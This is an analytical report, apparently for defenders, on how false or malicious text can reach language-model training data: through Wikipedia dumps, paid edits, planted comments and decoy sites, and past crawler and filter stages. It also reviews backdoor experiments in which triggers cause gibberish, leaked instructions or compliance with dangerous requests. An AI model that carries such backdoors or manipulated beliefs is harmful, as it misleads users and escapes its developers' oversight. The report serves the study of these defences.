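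These averages don't give the odds for a particular company. Many people watch a famous firm's article and would quickly undo a crude insertion, while an obscure manufacturer's article may go unread for weeks. A small firm may also have no article to attack.

### Copying in random order, or waiting a day

Frontrunning depends on moderators being slower than the copy, so the defences give them more time. One is to copy the articles in a random order spread over a longer period. The attacker then has no particular moment to aim for and has to keep the edit alive throughout. If moderators need an average time Δ to find a bad edit and the copying lasts for a time T, the share of articles protected is roughly

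1 − Δ/T

With Δ at 2.5 hours and T at 24 hours, that comes to about 89.5%. This assumes the attacker does not keep using new accounts to restore the edit.

The other defence is for Wikipedia to hold back each copy and apply editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that lengthening this delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors undo from 50% to 90%. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to make more changes.

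Waiting has much smaller drawbacks than hashing. A day's delay hardly matters to a developer who will spend months training a model, and the developer does not have to discard good articles. Neither defence stops an edit that moderators would not recognise as bad however long they looked at it, and both are weaker for articles that get little attention and for languages with few editors.

Common Crawl could not easily use either method. It has no moderators to undo bad changes to other people's websites, and it has no trusted earlier version to compare a page with, because honest pages change without limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a statement only if many independent sites agree on it, but they leave the details to others. Such a rule would make it harder to plant a lie about Tarnbrook, but it would also discard a true report that only one newspaper had published.

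### What Wikimedia had changed by 2026

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt the system that makes the copies, apparently for other reasons.

In January 2026 the foundation decided to publish the output of a new export system and to stop making extra mid-month copies. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), the public work ticket for the change, recommends the new files because they are more stable. An earlier ticket, Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, also gives reliability as the purpose. Neither ticket mentions poisoning, a random copying order or a delay for review. Some related tasks are not public, so the foundation may have done more than it has announced.

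The old system is also still in place. By August 2026 the download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, directed people to the new exports and marked the old ones as deprecated. But in the January ticket, an engineer said there was no plan to withdraw the older file of mainly articles, which one user relied on for several automated tasks.

Fewer copies give an attacker fewer chances, but each copy now stays the latest for longer, so the change by itself does little for security.

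A live feed of edits may protect a dataset better. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's service for large users of its content, streams every change, so a company can update an existing corpus without rebuilding it. A developer who applies these changes receives both the vandal's edit and the later correction. This helps only if the developer keeps updating until training begins, and some do not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, dates the model's Wikipedia text to March 2023. The institute took that text from an older corpus, although it collected web pages up to the end of 2024. A malicious edit captured in the 2023 copy could have reached a model released more than two years later.

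### How much of a model's data comes from Wikipedia

Frontrunning matters less if Wikipedia is a small part of what a model reads, and its share has fallen steeply.

| Training data | Share from Wikipedia | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | over 75% of words | Carlini and colleagues |
| The Pile | 1.5% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Dolma 3, final mix | 0.04% of tokens | *Olmo 3* |

Wikipedia has grown since BERT, an influential language model released in 2018, but the rest of the training data has grown thousands of times faster. The figure for Dolma 3 includes Wikibooks, a sister project of Wikipedia.

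One published estimate seems to contradict this trend. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, by tampering with Wikipedia alone. They multiplied Wikipedia's share of the data (4.3%) by the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could alter (6.5%). The result is higher than the 0.1% poisoning rate in their main experiments, so they judged that an attacker could achieve that rate.

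The 4.3% is probably a slip. The data came from a corpus called Dolma, and Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, list 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion. That is 0.14%. A later version of the corpus counted these articles twice, and their share still came to only about 0.4%. With the lower share, the same multiplication gives

6.5% × 0.14% ≈ 0.009%

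which is about thirty times less than the published estimate and well below 0.1%. For Dolma 3 the result is about 0.003%.

Even these results overstate what an attacker could do. The 6.5% is a share of articles, and an article counts even if only one of its sentences is malicious. To reach 0.009%, an attacker would have to replace the full text of about 400,000 articles in a single copy without being blocked.

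So the argument that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a modern corpus through Wikipedia does not hold. Zhang and colleagues tried to change a model's beliefs about products only at that rate. However, their gibberish backdoor survived post-training at 0.001%, and an attacker could in theory still poison that much of a corpus through Wikipedia.

Graf and colleagues use a different measure and reach the same view of Wikipedia's importance. They give its share as 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. That figure is for the pool of candidate data, where Wikipedia accounts for 6.67 million of 9.97 billion documents, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool*. In the mix the institute used for training, Wikipedia's share of documents rises to about 0.11%, because quality filtering and mixing removed a larger proportion of the web pages than of the encyclopedia. Its share of tokens stays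 at 0.04%.

Graf and colleagues point out that planted comments could reach about 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages, which is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to the pool. The comparison is a little unfair, because an attacker would reach 0.13% only by trying to comment on every page in the archive, which would take billions of attempts. Still, they are right that studying Wikipedia alone reveals little about most of the data.

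Wikipedia still offers an attacker one advantage because its text goes through so little filtering. For *Olmo 3*, the developers stripped out the formatting and dropped documents of 25 words or fewer, and about 64% of the encyclopedia documents in the pool went into the final mix. A comment on a random web page is far less likely to get that far. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data, Wikipedia's shrinking share offers less protection than it seems to. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents, a tiny fraction of Wikipedia, were enough to plant a backdoor.

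Developers can also give small sources extra weight. The makers of Olmo 3 say that valuable sources too small to matter in pretraining are better saved for midtraining, a shorter, later stage that uses selected data. A developer who used Wikipedia in midtraining would give each article more weight, including any that an attacker had altered.

Frontrunning could still put a false version of Tarnbrook's article into a corpus, but it would be only one of the documents that mention the firm. That might matter for a company with little web coverage, but much less for a well-known one.

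### Paid edits that nobody reverts

People who want to change a company's Wikipedia article can make small, plausible edits that other editors leave alone. This method is slower, but the edits don't need to be timed.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Portland, a London public relations firm, had outsourced Wikipedia edits relating to some of its clients, including the state of Qatar. According to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, the bureau said it had evidence of such edits between 2016 and 2024. Many of the edits up to 2021 allegedly came from Web3 Consulting.

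One of the articles concerned AGRA, an organisation backed by the Gates Foundation that promotes industrial farming methods in Africa. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* recounts the bureau's finding that consultants working for Portland secretly removed critical material from the article, including evaluations of AGRA's work. They used sockpuppets, accounts that one person runs while posing as several people. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of AGRA, but the finding about the edits came from the bureau.

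Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the bureau that blatant changes are easy to spot, but "small Wikipedia edits punch above their weight" because readers hardly notice them. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) also quotes his warning that such material is very hard to withdraw once it has spread.

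These edits were obviously meant to influence people who read Wikipedia. Any effect on training data would be a side effect, and the reports don't test whether any model's answers changed. But patient editing is better than frontrunning in almost every way for getting text into a corpus. An edit that stands for two years is in every copy made during that time. Random copying orders and a day's delay don't prevent this, because both rely on an editor noticing the problem soon. The edit also gives a filter no sign of an attack, because the result is a well-written encyclopedia article with something left out.

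The same need to go unnoticed limits what this method can achieve. A consultant can soften a paragraph or remove a mention of a critical study, but a bizarre claim or a hidden trigger would attract attention. Criticism deleted from Wikipedia also remains in the newspapers and reports where it first appeared, and a model may well have been trained on those too. The method suits a client who wants a somewhat kinder description.

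A company that suspects a rival of altering its Wikipedia article can at least investigate, because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, with its time and the account that made it. Editors can then repair the live page, but not the copies already made. Olmo 3's training data includes text copied in March 2023, during the period of the alleged Portland edits, so it still contains whatever was in those articles when they were copied.

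## How much planted text gets past crawlers and data filters

Volunteers check Wikipedia's articles, and developers filter them only lightly. People check most other web pages less closely, but text planted there has to get through more steps before a model can learn from it. Developers added these steps to respect site owners' wishes, save computing time and remove bad writing. Some also discard a lot of poison, although they weren't designed to catch it.

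### Permission to crawl

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages they do not want crawlers to copy. Each rule applies to all crawlers or to a named one, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. A crawler can ignore the file, but the best-known ones seem to obey it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which the AI crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all followed the rules.

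In early 2023, hardly any sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. Within a year, according to *terms.txt* (2026), such restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in the corpora that researchers audited and more than a quarter of the tokens from the best-maintained sites.

Most ordinary sites still let AI crawlers in. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that asked developers not to train on their content ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

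Many site owners had not chosen to opt out themselves, as one online-shop platform's default setting accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Platforms that opted customers out by default had the opt-out on 60% to 95% of their sites, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to switch it on. A platform can therefore withdraw thousands of small shops' product pages from future training data with a single software update.

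Robots.txt rules usually name crawlers rather than purposes, so a site can refuse a company's training crawler and admit its search crawler only if the company runs them separately. *terms.txt* reports that mixed-use bots make more than a third of classified crawler requests. Developers have begun to address this, and since 30 October 2026 Anthropic has been introducing support for a general "no AI training" signal, which it follows on sites that do not name its training crawler, ClaudeBot.

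At Google, the effect of an opt-out depends on which division trains the model. Publishers can use a control called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of training for Gemini models, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). But at a court hearing in Washington, an executive at Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini, confirmed that the search division could still train on those pages for use in search, The Decoder reported. A government lawyer also produced a Google document from August 2024 showing that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out, according to The Edge Singapore.

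### Who is left after the blocking

When a site blocks a crawler, it excludes all its text, true or false. People who plant text on their own sites want crawlers to collect it, so blocking mostly removes honest text. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites that a rating service classes as misinformation. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites, according to the figures Lawenda quotes.

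Suppose the newspapers that have tested Tarnbrook's kettles block AI crawlers, while a site that invents stories about the firm does not. The invented stories then make up a larger share of what the crawlers collect about Tarnbrook. The study cannot show that this happens in practice, because the researchers recorded sites' requests to crawlers without checking whether crawlers followed them, and could not see the leading developers' training data. Their classification also relies on human judgement and mostly covers English-language sites.

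Agreements to obtain text and older copies of blocked sites may reduce the imbalance. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions partnerships that may include access to non-public archives. Blocks also apply mainly to new material. Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot as a request to exclude a site's future content, so it may keep using copies it made earlier. The imbalance is therefore likely to be greatest for recent events, which the older copies do not cover.

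Researchers who judge the web by Common Crawl will also think it more open to AI developers than it is, because the archive has few pages from sites that block its crawler. Lawenda compared the Slovak sites in the archive with a random sample from the national registry and found that the archive missed about a third of the opt-outs.

### Decoy pages

Some website owners deliberately serve junk to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied two kinds of tool that do this. A tarpit answers a crawler with an endless series of linked, generated pages, mainly to waste its time. A data-poisoning service supplies text and computer code that read normally but contain deliberate mistakes. Site owners can serve such pages only to crawlers.

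A tarpit changes what a crawler collects by using up its requests. The team ran a crawler on their own copy of a tarpit called Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 left to visit when it reached the team's limit of 1,500 requests. Crawler operators can contain the damage by setting a similar limit for each site, but they may then miss pages on large legitimate sites.

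The team then searched Common Crawl for output from eight decoy sites whose addresses people had posted on Reddit. Three sites, all run by the makers of the tools, got into the archive and contributed 564 different documents between January and June 2026. The other five failed for various reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another loaded its text by script, so the archive stored the page without that text. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent site that used the poisoning service.

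A page in the archive may not reach a training corpus, so the team searched part of FineWeb, a published corpus built from Common Crawl. The two monthly crawls they searched had captured 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and one of those pages was among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. The page was meaningless and probably harmless, but its presence shows that text from a decoy site can reach a released corpus.

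People use these tools to protest against AI companies in general, not to change what models say about a particular firm. In the Reddit communities devoted to the dispute over AI, only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that people discussed or reported involved data poisoning. The tools are still useful as evidence because somebody actually published the text and a public crawler stored it, whereas most research on the subject relies on simulations.

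### From web page to plain text

Extraction software keeps or removes a passage based on how the page is built, regardless of who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

Graf and colleagues took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with planted text averaging about 38 words, and ran the program used to extract page text for Dolma 3. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Other developers' programs keep different parts of a page, so a comment that one program drops may end up in another developer's training data.

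Graf and colleagues found that text advertisements do not reach the corpus, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to put their words on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Of those slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Most of the rest were signals that the team could not classify, a few were image banners, and none contained a text advertisement.

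The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that did run the scripts. Most slots were now filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate embedded page whose contents the extraction software could not read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. About two thirds of that text was topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray program code. Advertising networks isolate advertisements for unrelated reasons, but doing so also helps keep them out of training data. The test excluded sponsored articles, which publishers approve themselves and which would be hard to place in large numbers.

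### Filters for bad writing

The next steps discard whole sites or documents. Address blocklists drop sites that someone has already found objectionable. OpenAI consults a US government list of notorious piracy markets, and the makers of TildeOpen removed a known propaganda network. A blocklist misses sites that nobody has reported, and it can remove a false comment on a respectable site only by removing the whole site.

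Language filters keep documents that appear to be in the right language, whether or not they make sense. FineWeb's filter scored the Nepenthes page 0.985 out of 1 for being English.

Rule-based filters check for signs of a broken or worthless page, such as too many symbols, and whether a page passes can depend almost entirely on its format. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout of one tarpit, filled it with generated nonsense and changed one feature of the format at a time. Depending on the format, between 0% and 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters.

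Deduplication, which is meant to save computing time, worked well on one blogger's tarpit because the site reused a small stock of pages. Its 179 captures contained only 55 different documents. The other two decoy sites kept generating new text, and deduplication removed only 16 of their 525 captures. Deduplication made no difference to the planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested.

Quality classifiers are small models that developers train on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested such classifiers on output from Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service. Three team members checked 322 samples by hand and found mistakes in 68% of them. Yet one educational-value classifier scored the service's text slightly higher than ordinary FineWeb text (1.21 against 1.14). Another classifier, from the DCLM corpus, accepted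 42.6% of the service's text, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages.

The researchers also ran the service's text through all the filters for three corpora. C4 is an older, widely used corpus.

| Type of text | Passed FineWeb's filters | Passed C4's filters | Passed DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
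| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Tarpit pages | 0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0–2.0% |

The low figures for DCLM are not reassuring, because its filters removed genuine text just as thoroughly. Poison Fountain mostly imitates technical documentation, and a rule that removed many of its documents removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. In two of the corpora, the poison passed the filters at a higher rate than unfiltered web pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the web pages were in English.

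Filtering made almost no difference for computer code. When the team applied the filters from StarCoder2, a model for programmers, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-hosting site GitHub. About two thirds of the poisoned code contained mistakes both before and after filtering. StarCoder2 was trained on public code collections rather than web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the poisoned code to one of those collections.

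The researchers did not train a model on Poison Fountain, so it may not work as poison. They therefore repeated the test with three sets of poison that had worked against models in earlier research. They compared the poisoned documents with their clean originals, and the pass rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Those attacks targeted training data other than web pages, but the result is consistent with the other findings. Filters that measure form should pass well-formed false statements about as often as well-formed true ones.

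### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13% for planted comments combines these steps. They sampled 181,857 pages from what was then Common Crawl's latest crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then followed simulated comments through extraction and the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Dolma 3. The table applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

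| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three rates multiply to about 5.5%, and the whole chain comes to

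0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but 0.13% is the figure that follows from its measurements.

Most of the loss is caused by the pages rather than the planted words. Most pages have no comments, and many of the others fail because they are badly formatted or not in English. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often than pages with planted ones (7.2% against 5.5%), but the researchers do not consider the gap significant. Once a comment is on a page, its estimated chance of reaching the corpus is about 4%, much higher than 0.13%.

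The 0.13% is hard to compare with Wikipedia's 0.067% because it is a share of raw crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's figure is a share of a collection from which developers had already removed many pages. If an attacker commented everywhere, poisoned pages would therefore make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. But each of those pages would contain only about 38 planted words, whereas Wikipedia contributes whole articles, so comments look much less important by volume of text than the two percentages suggest.

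The figure is more useful for estimating effort. If 250 poison documents are enough for a backdoor, as one experiment found, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million to allow for worse odds. They consider this feasible with automation, but so many attempts would also be conspicuous.

The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which make it too high. The researchers ran no live tests. Instead, they replaced existing comments in Common Crawl's copies of pages, and those comments had already got past any moderators. They also considered only pages that the crawler had fetched, and did not account for the chance that it never returns to a page after someone comments. They acknowledge that sites may have protections against automated posting that a stored page does not show.

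According to the paper's appendix, about 23% of pages with comments let people comment without creating an account. If an attacker could post only on those pages, the overall estimate would fall further, to about 0.03%. However, the appendix must use a different sample, because it lists 372,883 pages with comments, twice the total number of pages in the main sample. An attacker could also create accounts, so the 23% is only a rough indication of how much a login requirement might help.

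The researchers also tested only one set of filters. Poison Fountain's text passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time depending on the corpus, so comments could be far more or less likely to pass other filters. Private developers may use different crawlers and filters. The estimate applies only to English, and Graf and colleagues are concerned about languages with less text online, where the same amount of poison would make up a larger share of the total.

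### Rewriting the text

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. As a side effect, this disrupts some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to paraphrase planted documents that had passed all the filters, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. They tested four kinds of poison, with 257 to 310 documents for each.

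| Purpose of the poison | What the researchers looked for | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense answers | Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions | Text repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Obeying dangerous requests | Trigger string | 6.7% |
| Belief manipulation | Claim that one entity is better than another | 65.3% |

Random characters and exact repetition do not survive a paraphrase because the rewriting model removes them as bad writing. For the third kind, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but without its trigger it could no longer teach the intended backdoor. By contrast, a good paraphrase should preserve a claim about a company, because the claim is part of the text's meaning. Rewriting therefore protects least against the attack that a company such as Tarnbrook is most likely to worry about. It may even make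 such a claim more convincing by removing clumsy wording that a quality filter would have marked down.

The experiment used one rewriting model and one instruction, and the instruction did not mention manipulation. Developers could tell the model to leave out unsupported comparisons between brands, but this would also remove genuine opinions from reviews.

### What the leading developers disclose

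Outsiders can repeat these tests on open corpora because the developers publish the filters. The largest companies reveal much less, even though EU law now requires them to publish a summary of each model's training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should name the crawlers, give the period of collection and describe the scraped content in detail.

OpenAI lists Common Crawl and GPTBot among the sources of training data for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It collected the crawled material between about March 2013 and May 2026, and says it deduplicated the data and filtered it for quality and safety. The most relevant sources include "community and general-interest sites", so people other than the site owners probably wrote some of the text.

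Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl, along with ClaudeBot. For its later model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives only "deduplication and classification" as examples of its filtering. Google lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers don't access pages behind a password or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. None of the three summaries mentions deliberate manipulation of training data, although a developer might prefer not to publicise its defences against it.

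The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed these documents in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. The group also cited a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignores some paywalls and blocks, which conflicts with the test in which Common Crawl's crawler obeyed robots.txt.

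AIAL's ongoing assessment, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the training data summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ for usefulness and the one for Gemini 3 Pro a C. A few small developers, such as the French company Pleias, earn an A+. A firm that finds a false page about itself therefore cannot tell from the large developers' summaries whether those developers trained on it.

Large developers keep their data filters secret, which makes the filters harder for attackers to study. It also prevents anyone outside the companies from measuring whether those filters stop planted text better than public filters do.

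### What better defences would cost

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences aimed at planted comments, but they did not measure how much good text each would remove.

Developers could strip comments from pages before extraction, or put them through separate filters. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, so stripping them would remove little from a whole corpus. But it would remove the main content of forums, and customers' comments may be most of what anyone has written about a firm like Tarnbrook. Separate filters would keep some of this text, but they would have to distinguish planted complaints from real ones, and quality scores do not help with that.

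Developers could also weight text by where it came from and who could have written it. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that accept comments without a login, or giving them less weight in training. Applying this rule to whole pages would penalise careful articles that have open comments underneath. Developers could instead favour publishers with good reputations, but those are the most likely to block AI crawlers, and a small site with a true story about a large company would have less influence on the model.

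A narrower use of provenance would take very little effort. The people behind the three archived decoy sites had announced them publicly, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers watch for such announcements and exclude the sites' addresses. This works only against people who want attention, and most people who plant false claims about a company don't want it.

Developers could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag any new comments. This only works for pages crawled more than once, and it would flag every active discussion. Developers could reasonably use the flags to decide what to inspect, but deleting everything flagged would remove all active discussions from the corpus.

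Website owners could require a login to comment, limit how fast anyone can post, and use moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. One blogging platform runs about 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' appendix, so changing its default settings could protect a large part of the web. Lawenda's figures on opt-outs suggest that few owners would switch these settings on themselves, so they would have to be on by default. A login requirement also discourages honest people who have something brief to add. The burden falls on site owners, who would get less spam but no share of the benefit to AI developers. These measures don't stop attackers from publishing false text on their own sites.

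The most direct defence is to check whether the text is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend this for factual claims and for code, but automating it may be difficult. They asked six language models to find the mistakes in Poison Fountain's output and compared their answers with those of human checkers. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92. Stronger models may do better, but running them over trillions of tokens would be expensive. Many claims about a company are also hard to check regardless of budget. If an anonymous customer writes that a Tarnbrook kettle leaked after a week, there may be no other record of whether it did.

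## How many documents it takes to change a model

Planted text that gets past the filters can change a model only if there is enough of it. Some researchers measure the amount by the poisoning rate, which is the share of training tokens that come from poison documents, while others count the documents. Corpora vary so much in size that the same attack can look almost impossible by one measure and easy by the other.

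For a poisoning rate ε, a corpus of D tokens and poison documents of L tokens each, the number of documents is

N = ε × D / L

The table uses 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The first two corpora are the standard sizes for the paper's smallest and largest models, and the third is a more realistic size for a recent model.

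| Corpus | Tokens needed for a 0.1% rate | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 4 trillion tokens | 4 billion | about 2.4 million | 0.00001% |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, the attacker must plant more documents as the training data grows. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, more data gives no protection and may even help the attacker, because developers are collecting text from more places.

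### Poisoning by percentage

Pretraining a model is expensive, so early research on poisoning large language models mostly targeted later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma corpus, then gave them ordinary post-training. In their main experiments, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poison.

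The team measured the success of the gibberish backdoor with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a second model predicts a text. They counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity was over 100, meaning roughly that the second model gave the average token less than a 1% chance. After post-training, some of the poisoned models produced gibberish for every test prompt that contained the trigger.

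The team then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, going down to 0.0001%. The effect was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. They chose this attack because it was their strongest, so the 0.001% figure does not apply to the others.

The attack meant to make models comply with dangerous requests did not measurably persist, but its trigger often made their responses incoherent. The failure is only mildly reassuring, because Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to answer such a request coherently, and that a more capable model might learn to comply from enough poisoned data.

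A third attack made models repeat their instructions when a trigger appeared, and the larger models leaked more than the smallest one. The team saw no clear pattern by size for the gibberish attack.

These experiments could not show whether the effect depended on the share of poison documents or on their number. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens of poison. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, so the same rate would mean more poison.

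### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, kept the number of poison documents fixed while the corpus grew, to separate the effect of their number from that of their share of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after earlier research on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount.

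Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poison documents, scattered at random. The team trained every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poison was again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a rare trigger, partly because researchers can measure this without post-training the model first. The team had the models continue 300 ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

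The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed at every size with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. That number was enough even for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the results were not identical. According to the charts in Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the results were similar across all four models. The figure of 250 is not an exact threshold, because the team tested no number between 100 and 250.

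One possible explanation, from Souly and colleagues, is that two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model reads more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Dilution seems to have been weak anyway, since the behaviour appeared after about the same number of poison documents in the runs with half and double the data.

The team found a similar pattern with another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published intermediate versions. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poison documents the model was trained on.

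In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed barely depended on the size of the dataset. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the language switch passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at each size. They fitted a formula to the results in which the required number grows with log(log n), where n is the size of the dataset, which is so slow that it makes little practical difference. But they warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

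The result weakens one argument for safety, that large training sets dilute the effect of poisoned documents, but the earlier obstacles remain. According to Anthropic, attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, rather than by how many examples they could insert.

### What clean training removes

The 72 models went through no post-training, so the main experiment shows only that a backdoor can form. In smaller tests, Souly and colleagues looked at whether it lasts.

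The researchers first continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last. The speed varied between three versions of the poisoning, which the team considered too few to explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect, and in Meta's Llama 3.1, about 100,000 clean examples brought a backdoor's success rate close to zero.

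The team also imitated safety training. Since German answers stood in for harmful ones, they trained the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. A hundred of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut Pythia's to almost zero.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that gibberish survives post-training, but the imitation safety training worked directly against the unwanted behaviour, whereas ordinary post-training contains few examples aimed at stopping gibberish. Developers do train models to refuse dangerous requests, which may be why that backdoor failed to persist. They are unlikely to include examples that correct a planted claim about kettles made by Tarnbrook, the invented manufacturer, so such a claim might survive more easily. This last point is an inference, because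 neither team compared post-training with and without examples about the poisoned subject.

### Tests with more data

Souly and colleagues' largest corpus was small by current standards. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They included harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One trigger switches the output from English to French and another to German. The triggers worked in 89.6% to 99.3% of tests.

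This shows that backdoors can form in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it does not test the 250-document result. Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, in corpora only about 8 to 15 times larger than the one Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model. An attack with that much poison could be expected to succeed whether success depends on the poison's share of the corpus or on the number of poisoned samples.

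Gaperon also shows how far developers have moved from the Chinchilla ratio. Its smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant only because larger models learn faster, a small model trained on an enormous corpus might need more of them, but nobody has shown whether it does.

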